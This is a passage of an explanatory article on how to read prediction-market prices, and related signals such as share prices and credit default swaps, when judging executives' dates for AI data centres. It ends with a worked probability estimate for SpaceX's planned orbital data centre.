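The trading on Polymarket drew more attention. The blockchain analytics firm Bubblemaps found 16 accounts that together made more than $340,000 on Huang's return. Their owners had funded all 16 in the week before the announcement, 11 of them only hours before it. One account paid 3 cents for contracts on his return by the end of November and 10 cents for contracts on his return by the end of December, and won more than 18 times its stake.

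Verbalaitis (2026) notes in *‘Suspicious’ Polymarket Accounts Cash In* that Bubblemaps grouped the Polymarket accounts by similar trading patterns, and that such bets do not prove advance knowledge. Some people also won under their own names. Edwin Dorsey, a former hedge fund worker, made $928,000 on an Nvidia bet (Hindustan Times, *Kalshi trader ‘Kenobi’ makes nearly $2 million, scores $928K from Nvidia bet*, 2026).

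People who build data centres have a similar advantage and may have months to use it. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the CFTC's Rule 180.1, a trader generally breaks US law only by deceptively obtaining or using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who sells Yes contracts after reading a confidential construction schedule would probably break the rule, but an outsider who trades after counting chillers in a satellite image would not.

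Some exchanges' rules go further than the law, and companies can add their own restrictions. A 2010 law also bars federal employees from using confidential government information to trade for their own gain. That would cover the FERC staff who review gas pipelines for data centres.

Prosecutors began to enforce these rules on prediction markets in 2026:

- On 27 May, they charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with using his employer's confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*. His lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges in September, as Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reported.
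- They accused a soldier of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket has referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*.
- In September, an employee of the accounting firm KPMG reportedly faced charges over bets on companies that the firm audited, as Tupikova (2026), in *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, wrote.

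The Google case was the first of its kind against an employee of a public company. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advises companies to check whether their trading policies cover prediction markets.

A new CFTC rule will require exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). The rule may have little effect on Polymarket's offshore exchange, which is outside the agency's effective supervision.

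The argument for tolerating insiders is that they make prices more accurate. The economist Robin Hanson, who developed much of the theory of prediction markets, has long argued that a market built to produce forecasts benefits when the best-informed people trade in it.

Bets on military events suggest how insider trading in these markets might work. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, found 152 Polymarket accounts that won 97.2% of their long-shot bets on military markets. That rate would be less striking if the researchers had chosen the accounts partly for winning. One such account bet on American military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, and two other traders copied it with bets of $200,000 and $100,000. Copying lets a fairly small inside trade move a price a long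 way.

Opponents argue that insiders take money from everyone else. Raw Story's *'Time to shut them down'* (2026) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who wants the markets shut down and says they bring "no social benefit". Insiders could also make the odds less accurate, because people who keep losing to them may stop trading. In the Glosten and Milgrom example, the gap between the dealer's buying and selling prices is 2 cents when one trader in fifty is informed and 20 cents when one in five is.

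Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replies that transparent trading helps expose insiders (Stephanie 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). The Huang bets partly support his claim. Analysts spotted the accounts on the day of the announcement but could not say who owned them.

Even accurate inside trading may come too late to help someone judge a date a year ahead. The suspicious bets on Huang and on Iran came hours or days before the events.

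### People who can decide the outcome

Some traders can affect the event they are betting on. Levin and colleagues treat this as a separate risk from trading on secrets, and an executive can create it without placing a bet.

At the end of Coinbase's earnings call on 30 October 2025, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following a prediction market on what words the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", which settled several contracts as Yes. Traders had put about $84,000 into these markets on Kalshi and Polymarket. Armstrong later said he had done it spontaneously after a colleague shared a link, and there is no evidence that he had bet on the result.

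Opening a data centre early costs far more than reciting a few words. Contracts on announcements are closer to the Coinbase case, since Google or SpaceX could settle theirs with a press release about a single launch. The sums traded on these questions in 2026 were far too small to make anyone reschedule a launch, but changing the odds would have been much cheaper. With $967 of open orders, anyone who wanted an ambitious plan to look likely could have pushed the price up for a few hundred dollars and then cited the new odds.

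### Claims that have no contract

Most claims about a particular site have no prediction-market contract, but the company behind the site may be publicly traded, and people who trade its shares have good reason to investigate delays. On 10 November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because an outside developer was late with a data centre. CoreWeave did not name the developer, but the description fits Core Scientific's late site in Denton, Texas. CoreWeave's shares fell by about 16% the next day.

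The fall shows that investors disliked the news, but not how late the site would be. CoreWeave had lowered the midpoint of its revenue forecast by only about 3%, from $5.25 billion to $5.1 billion. The rest of the fall could reflect doubts about its other sites, its debts or the whole AI industry. Core Scientific's shareholders had also voted down CoreWeave's offer to buy their company less than two weeks earlier, which affected both companies.

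Small delays are even harder to see in a share price. Suppose one site accounts for 5% of a company's value and a six-month delay cuts the site's value by a tenth. The shares should fall by 0.5%, which is less than many technology shares move on an ordinary day. Share prices are more useful for detecting delays at a company with one or two sites than at Microsoft or Google.

Lenders have their own signal, the price of credit default swaps, which insure a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. Dividing the fee by the share of the debt that lenders would lose gives a rough yearly chance of default. In early December 2025, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost about 1.3% a year, the most since 2009. Under the usual assumption that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that implies a chance of about 2.2% a year (1.3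 ÷ 0.6).

That figure is an even less direct measure of a building schedule than a share price is, because Oracle could open every site late and still pay its debts. The fee also rises when Oracle borrows more, when investors doubt that OpenAI can pay its bills, or when they buy the insurance as a bet against AI spending in general.

Oracle's share price that month shows how such causes overlap. On 10 December the company raised its spending plans by $15 billion, and the shares fell by about 11% the next day. On 12 December Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some of OpenAI's data centres from 2027 to 2028. The shares fell by more than 4%, although Oracle denied any delay to the sites it needed to meet its contracts. Most of the week's fall came before the report, but someone looking only at the whole week would probably have blamed the delay.

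The price of a loan repaid from a single site's income would be a clearer signal, because it depends mainly on that site. But these loans trade mostly among banks and funds, and the public seldom sees the prices.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus can cover questions that no exchange lists, because forecasters don't need someone to bet against. Their users also work from public information, so their predictions can simply reflect an executive's claim, as a market price can. But forecasters often explain their reasoning in comments, so a reader can check whether anyone has looked at the permits or satellite images, which matters more than how many people made a forecast.

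## From a market price to a probability

A contract's price can differ from the probability of the event, even when the contract covers exactly what an executive promised and well-informed people trade it. The two are usually close for a contract that costs 50 cents and settles next week. But for one that costs 6 cents and has nineteen months left to settle, like Kalshi's contract on an orbital data centre in May 2026, the probability may be less than half the 6% its price suggests.

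### Prices and what traders believe

The usual defence of reading prices as probabilities comes from *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006). The paper first assumes that traders have log utility, meaning that doubling their money is worth the same to them however much they start with. Such traders bet more when they are richer and when the price is further from their own belief. The price at which purchases match sales is then exactly the average belief.

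Suppose two traders have $100 each, and one puts the chance of an event at 10% and the other at 30%. At 20 cents, the first wants to sell 62.5 contracts and the second wants to buy 62.5, so the price stays there. If the second trader had $300 instead, the price would settle at 25 cents, because traders with more money have more influence on the price. This influence improves the forecast if they became rich by being right in the past.

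If traders have other attitudes to risk, the price differs from their average belief, but usually by no more than about one percentage point when their beliefs span ten points. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found the largest gaps near zero and $1. A one-point gap hardly matters at 50 cents, but at 6 cents it is a sixth of the price.

They were replying to Manski (2004), whose *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* had shown how loose the link between price and traders' beliefs can be. Manski assumed that traders care only about their average gain and that each bets their entire fixed budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At 6 cents, Yes buyers put up 6% of the money and No buyers 94%. If budgets don't depend on beliefs, 6% of traders think the chance is above 6% and the other 94% think it is below.

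The average belief could therefore be as low as 0.4%, if the 94% think the event impossible and the rest put its probability just above 6%. It could be nearly 12%, if the 94% put the probability just below 6% and the rest are certain the event will happen. In general, the average lies between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*², where *p* is the price. Manski's example was a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003. It cost 75 cents, so the average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%.

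Wolfers and Zitzewitz answered that people who stake their whole budget on any small difference between their belief and the price are the extreme case. They also examined a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, which cost 55 cents on the eve of the 2004 American election. Polls at the time showed that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Under every set of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the average belief consistent with both figures was close to 55%.

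Marginal Revolution's blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argues that it is irrelevant whether a price equals traders' average belief. Supporters of prediction markets claim that the price predicts events well, which it can do without matching that average. For someone checking an executive's date, too, what traders believe matters less than how often events at a given price happen.

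### How often events at a given price happen

A market is calibrated if events priced at 30 cents happen about 30% of the time. The largest recent test is by Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who used 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts. He fitted this formula to groups of trades:

logit(P) = a + b · logit(price), where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

P is how often the event happened, and the price is in dollars. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so it is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. The intercept *a* moves all the estimates up or down, and the slope *b* moves them away from 50% or towards it. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the price equals the probability. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents, which is the favourite-longshot bias that Bürgi, Deng and Whelan found on Kalshi.

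On Kalshi, Le's average slope rises from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closes to 1.32 more than a month ahead. For a price of 6 cents, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.32, the steps are:

1. The odds are 0.06 ÷ 0.94, or 0.064, and their logarithm is −2.75.
2. Multiplying by 1.32 gives −3.63.
3. Turning the logarithm back into odds gives 0.0265, and 0.0265 ÷ 1.0265 is a probability of about 2.6%.

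The same steps turn a price of 24 cents into a probability of about 18%. The correction lowers the implied probability by only a quarter at this price, compared with more than half for a long shot.

The average hides large differences between subjects. The table applies Le's slopes for trades more than a month ahead, again with *a* = 0.

| Subject on Kalshi | Slope | 6 cents becomes | 24 cents becomes |
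|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.74 | 0.8% | 12% |
| Politics | 1.73 | 0.8% | 12% |
| Weather | 1.37 | 2.3% | 17% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.36 | 2.3% | 17% |
| Finance | 1.20 | 3.6% | 20% |
| Entertainment | 0.96 | 6.7% | 25% |

Technology is not one of the six subjects, and the results don't show which row a data centre would belong in. When Le left one subject out and predicted its slopes from the others, the predictions were poor, so the average of 1.32 is not a reliable estimate for a seventh subject. Setting *a* to zero is also a simplification, since Le estimated an intercept for every group.

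The range of prices and dates also limits how well the slopes apply to an orbital contract. Le used only trades between 5 and 95 cents, which just includes a price of 6 cents but excludes one of 4 cents. His longest category covers everything more than a month ahead, and a contract with eight years to run may behave differently from one with eight weeks. He also estimates that roughly half of the variation in slopes between groups is noise.

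In Kalshi's political markets, he found that large trades took place at prices further from the eventual frequencies than single-contract trades did, which is evidence against the idea that big bets carry better information. The slope was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. He found no such gap in sports, and the gap in Polymarket's political markets was too uncertain to rely on.

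Narrower studies show how much the error can change within one subject. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and hockey games. Prices matched results closely during most of a game, but hockey contracts priced between 10 and 40 cents in the last ten minutes almost never paid out.

The usual bias makes favourites too cheap, but *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) found the reverse in some bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the peak, contracts costing 75 to 95 cents were overpriced by about 10 cents. Two days ahead, contracts under 10 cents were overpriced by about 0.9 cents. Betting against all of those cheap contracts in July won 97.8% of the time and still lost 0.2% after fees. Long shots can therefore stay overpriced, because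 traders earn almost nothing by correcting them.

These two studies deal in minutes and days. On contracts that run for years, traders also lose whatever their money could have earned elsewhere.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a trader is certain that an event will not happen. Selling Yes at a price *p* amounts to buying No at 1 − *p*, and the trader collects $1 after *T* years. The same money invested elsewhere at a yearly rate *r* would grow to (1 − *p*)(1 + *r*)^T. The bet is better only if that is less than $1, which means

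p > 1 − (1 + r)^(−T)

At a 4% interest rate, the threshold is 3.8 cents for a contract with a year to run. Below that price, even someone certain that the event won't happen would earn less by selling Yes than by collecting interest. The price can therefore stay at 3 cents even if everybody thinks the event is impossible.

Polymarket had a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, No cost around 96 cents, according to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026). A buyer at that price earned about 4.2% for tying up money for most of a year, so the 4-cent price of Yes didn't necessarily mean that anyone thought the chance was 4%.

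The cost falls more heavily on people who sell long shots than on people who buy them. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains this with a 2012 analysis by Werner Antweiler. If the right price is 20 cents, someone who buys Yes at 18 gains 2 cents on 18, or 11%. Someone who sells at 22 has to put up 78 cents to gain 2, or about 2.5%. A price that is too low therefore attracts buyers much sooner than one that is too high attracts sellers, so the prices of long shots with distant dates drift upwards.

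Lionel Page and Robert Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades on the former exchange Intrade and found in 2013 that prices were reasonably accurate close to settlement but biased towards 50 cents earlier.

To measure the cost, Gebele and Matthes collected Polymarket contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven straight days. They treated the highest prices at each distance from settlement as the price of a practically certain dollar, and calculated a buyer's yearly return. That return averaged between 3.1% and 6.9%, depending on how close to the very highest prices they set the cutoff. Adjusting for it removed between 48% and 88% of the tendency of favourites to look more underpriced the further they were from settlement.

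The upper end of that range is probably too high. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that their method counts any doubt left in a price of 96 cents as a cost of waiting. They also excluded contracts whose price later collapsed, which makes the remaining favourites look safer than they were at the time.

### Kalshi's prices by year

Kalshi lists its orbital data centre question with several end dates. For each date, the table shows the price on 28 May 2026 and the Yes price above which a trader certain of No would do better selling Yes than earning 4% elsewhere. The last column gives that threshold if Kalshi pays 3.5% interest on the position.

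| Contract ends at the start of | Price of Yes | Threshold, no interest paid | Threshold, 3.5% interest paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 cents | 6.1 cents | 0.8 cents |
| 2029 | 10 cents | 9.7 cents | 1.2 cents |
| 2033 | 24 cents | 22.8 cents | 3.1 cents |
| 2035 | 31 cents | 28.6 cents | 4.1 cents |

The third column is very close to the prices. If money in a Kalshi contract earned nothing, all four prices would be consistent with a probability near zero, even the 31 cents that looks like nearly a one-in-three chance by 2035.

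The match does not establish that explanation, however, because another fits at least as well. If an orbital data centre of the required size had a 4% chance of appearing in each year that it had not yet appeared, the fair prices would be 6.3, 10.1, 23.6 and 29.6 cents. A constant yearly chance and a constant yearly return produce curves of the same shape, so prices by year cannot distinguish them. A constant chance would be an odd belief for anyone who follows SpaceX, though, because the company's plans would make the event much more likely in some years than in others.

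Kalshi's interest policy is the better test, and it counts against the simple version of the waiting story. Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in October 2024, at 4.05%. The rate moves with the Federal Reserve's and was 3.50% in early December 2026. The May rate may have been a little different, but at any rate near 3.50%, a trader certain of No had a good reason to buy it. Buying No on the 2035 contract at 69 cents would have returned 4.4% a year from the rise to $1, and about 8% with the interest.

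The wait for settlement can still explain the prices if potential sellers want a return of about 8% a year (between 7.6% and 8.1% for all four contracts). Some traders may want that much because, as Maresca points out, they could put the money in shares instead. A No contract on a data centre in orbit might also settle in an unexpected way, and a buyer who is wrong loses the whole stake.

Kalshi pays this interest only to users in the United States whose average monthly balance is at least $250, and calculates it on the last traded price, not on what the trader paid. The sums at stake are also small. Someone who bought 1,000 No contracts ending in 2028 would have tied up $940 for nineteen months to gain $60 before interest and fees.

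There is little evidence so far that paying interest makes long-dated prices more accurate. Maresca argues that too few long contracts have settled since the exchanges began paying interest, so he simulated markets in which AI language models traded on questions whose true probability he had set. Moving the settlement date from four days away to two years away made prices less accurate by an average of 0.72 percentage points, and paying interest removed about 83% of that added error. Interest also raised the share of their wealth that the simulated traders invested in the market from 17% to 62%.

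That 0.72 is far below the 4.7 to 10.9 points that Page and Clemen measured among people. One possible reason is that traders in real markets know less about distant events, whereas Maresca gave his traders the same information at both distances. Another is that language models may be more patient and consistent than human traders.

Gebele and Matthes find that near-certain contracts stay closer to $1 on Kalshi than similar ones do on Polymarket, and that the difference between near and distant dates is smaller on Kalshi. The exchanges also have different users and fees, so interest may not be the only cause. But if the cost of waiting is lower on Kalshi, some of the orbital contract's 6-cent price probably reflects real belief rather than that cost.

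Polymarket pays 4% a year, but only on the events it lists, which are American elections, the departure of certain national leaders and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. None of these concerns AI infrastructure, so money in its orbital contract earns nothing until settlement, and traders bear the full cost of waiting.

In August 2026, Yes on the contract ending in December 2027 cost 25 cents, and the cost of waiting for the payout was about 5 cents. If the people selling Yes wanted a 4% annual return, the 25-cent price corresponded to a chance of about 21%. Waiting could explain up to about 5 cents of the 23-cent gap between the two exchanges' prices in May, so most of the gap would have to come from the contracts' wording or thin trading.

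Applying both this adjustment for waiting and Le's slope to the same price would correct much of the same error twice. Both correct for the overpricing of distant long shots, and Gebele and Matthes attribute about half or more of that overpricing to waiting. At Polymarket's price of 25 cents, Le's slope of 1.32 gives 19%, close to the 21% from the waiting formula.

### Reading a price on a distant date

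Waiting also deters buyers of Yes, though they have less money at stake. Someone who puts the chance of an orbital data centre by 2035 at 40% could pay 31 cents for a contract worth 40 cents on average. Over eight and a half years that is a return of 3% a year, less than the 4% they could earn elsewhere. Page and Clemen used the term "no-trade region" for the range of beliefs that give people no reason to trade in either direction. The table gives that range at each of Kalshi's four prices for a trader who cares only about the average return and can earn 4% a year elsewhere.

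| Contract ends at the start of | Price of Yes | Beliefs that lead to no trade, no interest paid | Beliefs that lead to no trade, 3.5% interest paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6 cents | 0% to 6.4% | 5.3% to 6.0% |
| 2029 | 10 cents | 0.3% to 11% | 8.9% to 10.1% |
| 2033 | 24 cents | 1.6% to 31% | 22% to 25% |
| 2035 | 31 cents | 3.3% to 43% | 28% to 32% |

A reader can learn almost nothing from the 2035 price without interest, except that few traders with spare money think the event very likely or impossible. With interest, the ranges are narrow, and anyone who disagrees with the price by a few points has a reason to trade. They may not, though, because these questions attract so little money.

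A low price is better evidence that an event is unlikely than of exactly how unlikely it is. A price of 6 cents suggests that the chance by the end of 2027 is probably well under 20%, because at 20% a buyer would more than triple their money on average, and no plausible cost of waiting would put off someone who knew that. But the price does little to separate 1% from 6%, because at 1% a seller would put up 94 cents to gain an average of 5 cents over nineteen months, which many people would ignore.

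Comparing contracts with the same end date on the same exchange avoids much of the problem, because their buyers face the same wait. Suppose Yes on the orbital question costs 6 cents, and Yes on something nobody expects, such as the return of Jesus by the same day, costs 5. Then nearly all of the 6 cents comes from the wait or from buyers who like long shots, and traders think the data centre is only about one percentage point more likely than the return of Jesus. If Yes on the return of Jesus costs 1 cent, the difference is about five points. This comparison would directly test the match in Kalshi's prices, and anyone can make it on a day when both contracts have recent trades.

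Changes over time are informative for a similar reason. The time left on a contract ending in 2028 is almost the same on Monday as on Friday, so a sudden move must have some other cause. If a successful test launch takes the price from 6 cents to 12, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.1. That factor can be used directly in the odds form of Bayes' theorem, in place of a guess about how much the launch should matter. It is a low estimate, because applying Le's average slope would make it 2.7, and it would be larger if waiting accounted for much of the original 6 cents.

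If the price of the 2028 contract reflected only a 4% yearly return for tying up money until it settles, it should have fallen from 6.1 cents in late May 2026 to 3.8 cents by the following New Year, without any news. A constant yearly chance of 4% gives almost the same decline. A reader who sees the price fall from 6 cents to 4 over those seven months therefore learns nothing about SpaceX's schedule, while a price that stayed at 6 would mean that traders had become more hopeful.

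## Working out a probability for one claim: a satellite data centre in 2027

In a post on 24 August 2026, Musk promised the launch of an Nvidia Vera Rubin system in the fourth quarter of 2027 and "significant scale in 2028". The post suits a worked example because it gives a date and a piece of hardware, and because Kalshi and Polymarket each list a similar contract. The probabilities used here are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation.

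### Two events to check

The launch is the easier half to define. Musk meets his date if a SpaceX satellite carrying a Vera Rubin system with 72 GPUs is in orbit by 31 December 2027. The satellite has to reach orbit, but it does not have to work, because he promised only a launch. A launch before October counts as on time. Anyone can use the US Space Force's public catalogue to check whether the satellite is in orbit, but only SpaceX and Nvidia know what is inside it.

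"Significant scale" needs a threshold. The table shows how many satellites and launches each of four candidate thresholds would require, using the 175 kW average that SpaceX's satellite should supply. SpaceX's design gives 70 kW of computing per ton, and Starship should carry at least 100 tons, so each launch would carry at least 7 MW. The last column uses a more cautious figure of about 3.4 MW per launch from *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI.

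| Computing in orbit | Satellites | Launches, SpaceX's weights | Launches, Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 MW | about 570 | 15 | 29 |
| 1 GW | about 5,700 | 143 | 290 |
| 10 GW | about 57,000 | 1,430 | 2,900 |

A fair threshold is 100 MW running in orbit on 31 December 2028. SpaceX's prospectus uses a 100 MW data centre as its benchmark for ground sites. One megawatt would be too generous to Musk, because a single rocket could carry it. Ten gigawatts, his plan from June, would be too harsh. As of May, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Starship only 145 launches a year, a tenth of what that plan needs even using SpaceX's weight figures. A new $100 billion spaceport in Louisiana won't help in time, since Ehsan says its first launch will be in 2029 at the earliest.

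### The chance of a launch by the end of 2027

In the New York Times count, Musk met on time about 35% of the goals that had come due and could be checked. That rate may be too high for this claim, because two smaller counts gave 16% and 18%, nobody has flown a computer of this size, and SpaceX's prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for deployment. It may also be too low, because a single satellite is a demonstration, Musk has met several of his dates for demonstrations, and SpaceX's finance chief repeated the 2027 date in September.

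A second estimate comes from the four things that SpaceX needs by late 2027: a finished satellite, a rocket, a licence and the chips.

The satellite is the most doubtful of these. Musk wrote in August that the system was already designed, but NVIDIA wrote the same day that the companies were "working to adapt" the ground version. The design is firmer now. On 1 December, NVIDIA (2026) announced Kyber Galaxy, a space version of the rack that is a third of the size and weight, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* that a 2027 launch is still the plan.

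The announcement doesn't prove that a satellite is nearly ready. Tangermann (2026) points out in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* that it also suited Nvidia to announce something new that day, because its shares had fallen about 30% in six months and Congress was questioning its chief executive. SpaceX does have a head start on the rest of the spacecraft, because it can reuse solar panels and cooling technology from its newest Starlink satellites. According to TechSpot, a SpaceX engineer called the design simpler than a Starlink satellite because it needs no large antennas.

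Cooling is a specific reason for doubt. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light, and the amount follows the Stefan-Boltzmann law:

heat radiated = 2 × ε × σ × A × T⁴

A is the area of the radiator, T is its temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and ε, about 0.9 for a good coating, measures how well the surface radiates. The formula includes a 2 because both faces radiate. SpaceX's June design had up to 110 square metres of radiators for 120 kW of sustained computing, which gives a radiator temperature of about 48°C. That is acceptable, since Forethought puts the practical limit for the coolant at 40 to 60°C.

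The satellite's average power has since risen to 175 kW. The June radiators would then have to run at about 80°C, close to the 83 to 85°C at which chips automatically slow down. Keeping the radiators at 60°C would take about 140 square metres, before allowing for heat from the Sun and the Earth. SpaceX can build larger radiators but also has to test them.

Launching one satellite is less of a problem than launching hundreds. By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times. Its upper stage failed on three flights in a row, then came down under control on the next two, according to Forethought. The first satellite doesn't need Starship to be reusable or cheap. At 70 kW per ton it would weigh about 2.5 tons, so the launch would cost under $4 million even at today's price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram. The main risk is that a Starship failure in 2027 grounds the rocket for months. SpaceX's Falcon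 9 could lift the weight, but a satellite 20 metres tall would have to fold to fit inside it.

SpaceX's application for an FCC licence for a million satellites had drawn 1,500 objections by August, according to Ehsan. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, warned that SpaceX would have to launch 550 replacements a day. The arithmetic is right if each satellite lasts five years (1,000,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 365 = 548). But Amazon's objection is to the full network, and SpaceX could ask for separate permission to test one satellite.

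The chips are the easiest part. SpaceX needs one rack, and Nvidia helped to design the system that will hold it.

| Needed by late 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finished, tested satellite | 30% | 45% | 65% |
| A rocket that reaches orbit | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Permission from the FCC | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| The chips | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| All four, multiplied | 14% | 31% | 54% |

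Multiplying is correct only if the four conditions are independent, and they are not. A finished satellite already contains its chips, so including the 95% for chips counts part of the same risk twice. Money and management attention also help all four. If a finished satellite made the rocket 90% likely and the licence 95% likely, the overall chance would be 45% × 90% × 95%, or 38%. However the conditions are linked, the middle figures put the overall chance between 10% and 45%. The upper limit is the chance of the least likely condition. The lower limit applies if no two conditions ever fail together, so that their chances of failure (55%, 20%, 10% and 5%) add up to 90%.

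The list also leaves out problems nobody has thought of, which is how the planning fallacy arises. SpaceX might find a fault in the final tests, or hold the satellite back to launch it with others in 2028. If there is an 80% chance that nothing of this kind happens, the probability falls from 38% to about 30%, which is a reasonable estimate. It is close to the 35% base rate, but this is weak support because anyone who chooses the four ranges with the base rate in mind will tend to end up near it.

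### What computing in orbit would cost

Cost has little effect on whether the first satellite is launched, but it determines whether thousands follow. Orbit is attractive because of the sunlight. A satellite that orbits along the line between day and night is almost always in the sun, so its panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground. It also needs no grid connection and no batteries for the night, but all of its equipment has to be launched.

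Forethought compared the cost of 1 GW over five years in each place. The computing equipment costs $25.6 billion in every case.

| Site | Cost per GW over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, own power with full battery backup | $42.5 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
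| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

A data centre in orbit therefore costs the same as one on the ground when the launch price is around $100 per kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price. The last two rows also assume hardware 17% and 54% lighter than on the ground. Equipment accounts for two-thirds of the $37.6 billion cost, so even free power and free launches could save no more than about $12 billion.

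Getting to $100 depends on how often SpaceX can reuse both parts of Starship. Forethought puts the cost of building the booster at $60 million and the upper stage at $30 million, with $5 million to run each flight:

cost per kg = ($60m ÷ booster flights + $30m ÷ upper-stage flights + $5m) ÷ payload

If SpaceX throws away both the booster and the upper stage, the cost is $95 million for 200 tons, or $475 per kilogram. If it flies each part ten times, the cost falls to $14 million for 150 tons, or $93 per kilogram. Reusing only the booster gives $228 per kilogram, which is not enough. Ten flights is a modest target for a booster, since those of the smaller Falcon rocket typically fly about 15 times and one has flown 33 times. The upper stage is harder to reuse because it returns from orbit through heat of more than 1,400°C. By early 2026 SpaceX had never caught or reflown one. In NVIDIA's announcement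 of 1 December, Musk still described full reuse as a goal.

Failed chips are another cost, because no technician replaces them in orbit as one would on the ground, and the panels and radiators that served them are wasted. If 9% of chips fail each year, as Forethought assumes, 0.91⁵, or 62%, of the computing would be left after five years. The actual failure rate in space could be higher or lower.

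Today's laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, far too little to train a large model across many satellites. The satellites could still answer users' requests to a trained model, since each request can run on one satellite.

Cooling, often cited as the fatal objection, makes up only 2% to 5% of the total cost in this analysis. That estimate assumes radiators that shed about 175 watts per kilogram, 13 times as much as those on the International Space Station, and nobody has flown such radiators at this scale. If they performed no better than the station's, cooling would add about $3.5 billion per gigawatt at $100 per kilogram, which would eliminate the advantage over data centres on the ground.

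### The chance of 100 MW in 2028

Forethought describes a slow and a fast path and is especially unsure of both.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid reuse of Starship | Mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Starships built | 18 by 2031 | At least 48 by early 2028 |
| Wait between one ship's flights | 6 days | 1 day |
| Launches in a year | 1,095 | Over 10,000 |
| Computing in orbit | About 4 GW during 2031 | Up to 100 GW by the end of 2030 |

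Overall, it concludes that orbit will probably hold no meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, though much of the new capacity could go there during the 2030s. Musk's 2028 date would need something close to the fast path. On the slow path, nothing sizeable reaches orbit until 2031.

SpaceX has some reason to be more optimistic. It launched about 2,500 Starlink satellites in 2025, so its factories could build 570 in a year, although these would carry far more computing and produce far more heat. It could also afford them at today's prices. On Forethought's figures, 100 MW of computing equipment would cost $2.6 billion, and launching it at $1,500 per kilogram would cost about $2.1 billion using SpaceX's weights. SpaceX spent more than that total on equipment and construction for AI in the first three months of 2026. It may accept a loss at first, because it could take the market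 during a few years as the only company with cheap heavy launches.

Google's orbital test, which Barrett reported in October, also supports the optimists, because the company had planned its prototype satellites for 2027. In ground tests, its chips survived about 20 times the radiation they would receive in five years behind shielding.

Engineers outside these companies expect a longer wait. Karen Howard of the US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, told Giella (2026), in *Data centers in space*, that satellites able to replace large ground sites would come in the mid-2030s. She cited "significant engineering hurdles", because power, cooling and data transfer all have to improve without adding much weight. Howard's forecast and Forethought's are both about when orbital data centres could compete with those on the ground, which would take many gigawatts, so both could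 be right even if SpaceX put up 100 MW in 2028.

The chance of 100 MW depends on the first launch:

P(100 MW by end of 2028) = P(launch on time) × P(100 MW, given on time) + P(launch late) × P(100 MW, given late)

With a 30% chance that the first satellite is on time, a 20% chance of reaching 100 MW if it is, and a 3% chance if it is late, the overall probability is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.03, or about 8%. For 1 GW, chances of 5% if the satellite is on time and 0.5% if it is late would give about 2%.

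### Comparing the estimate with the price

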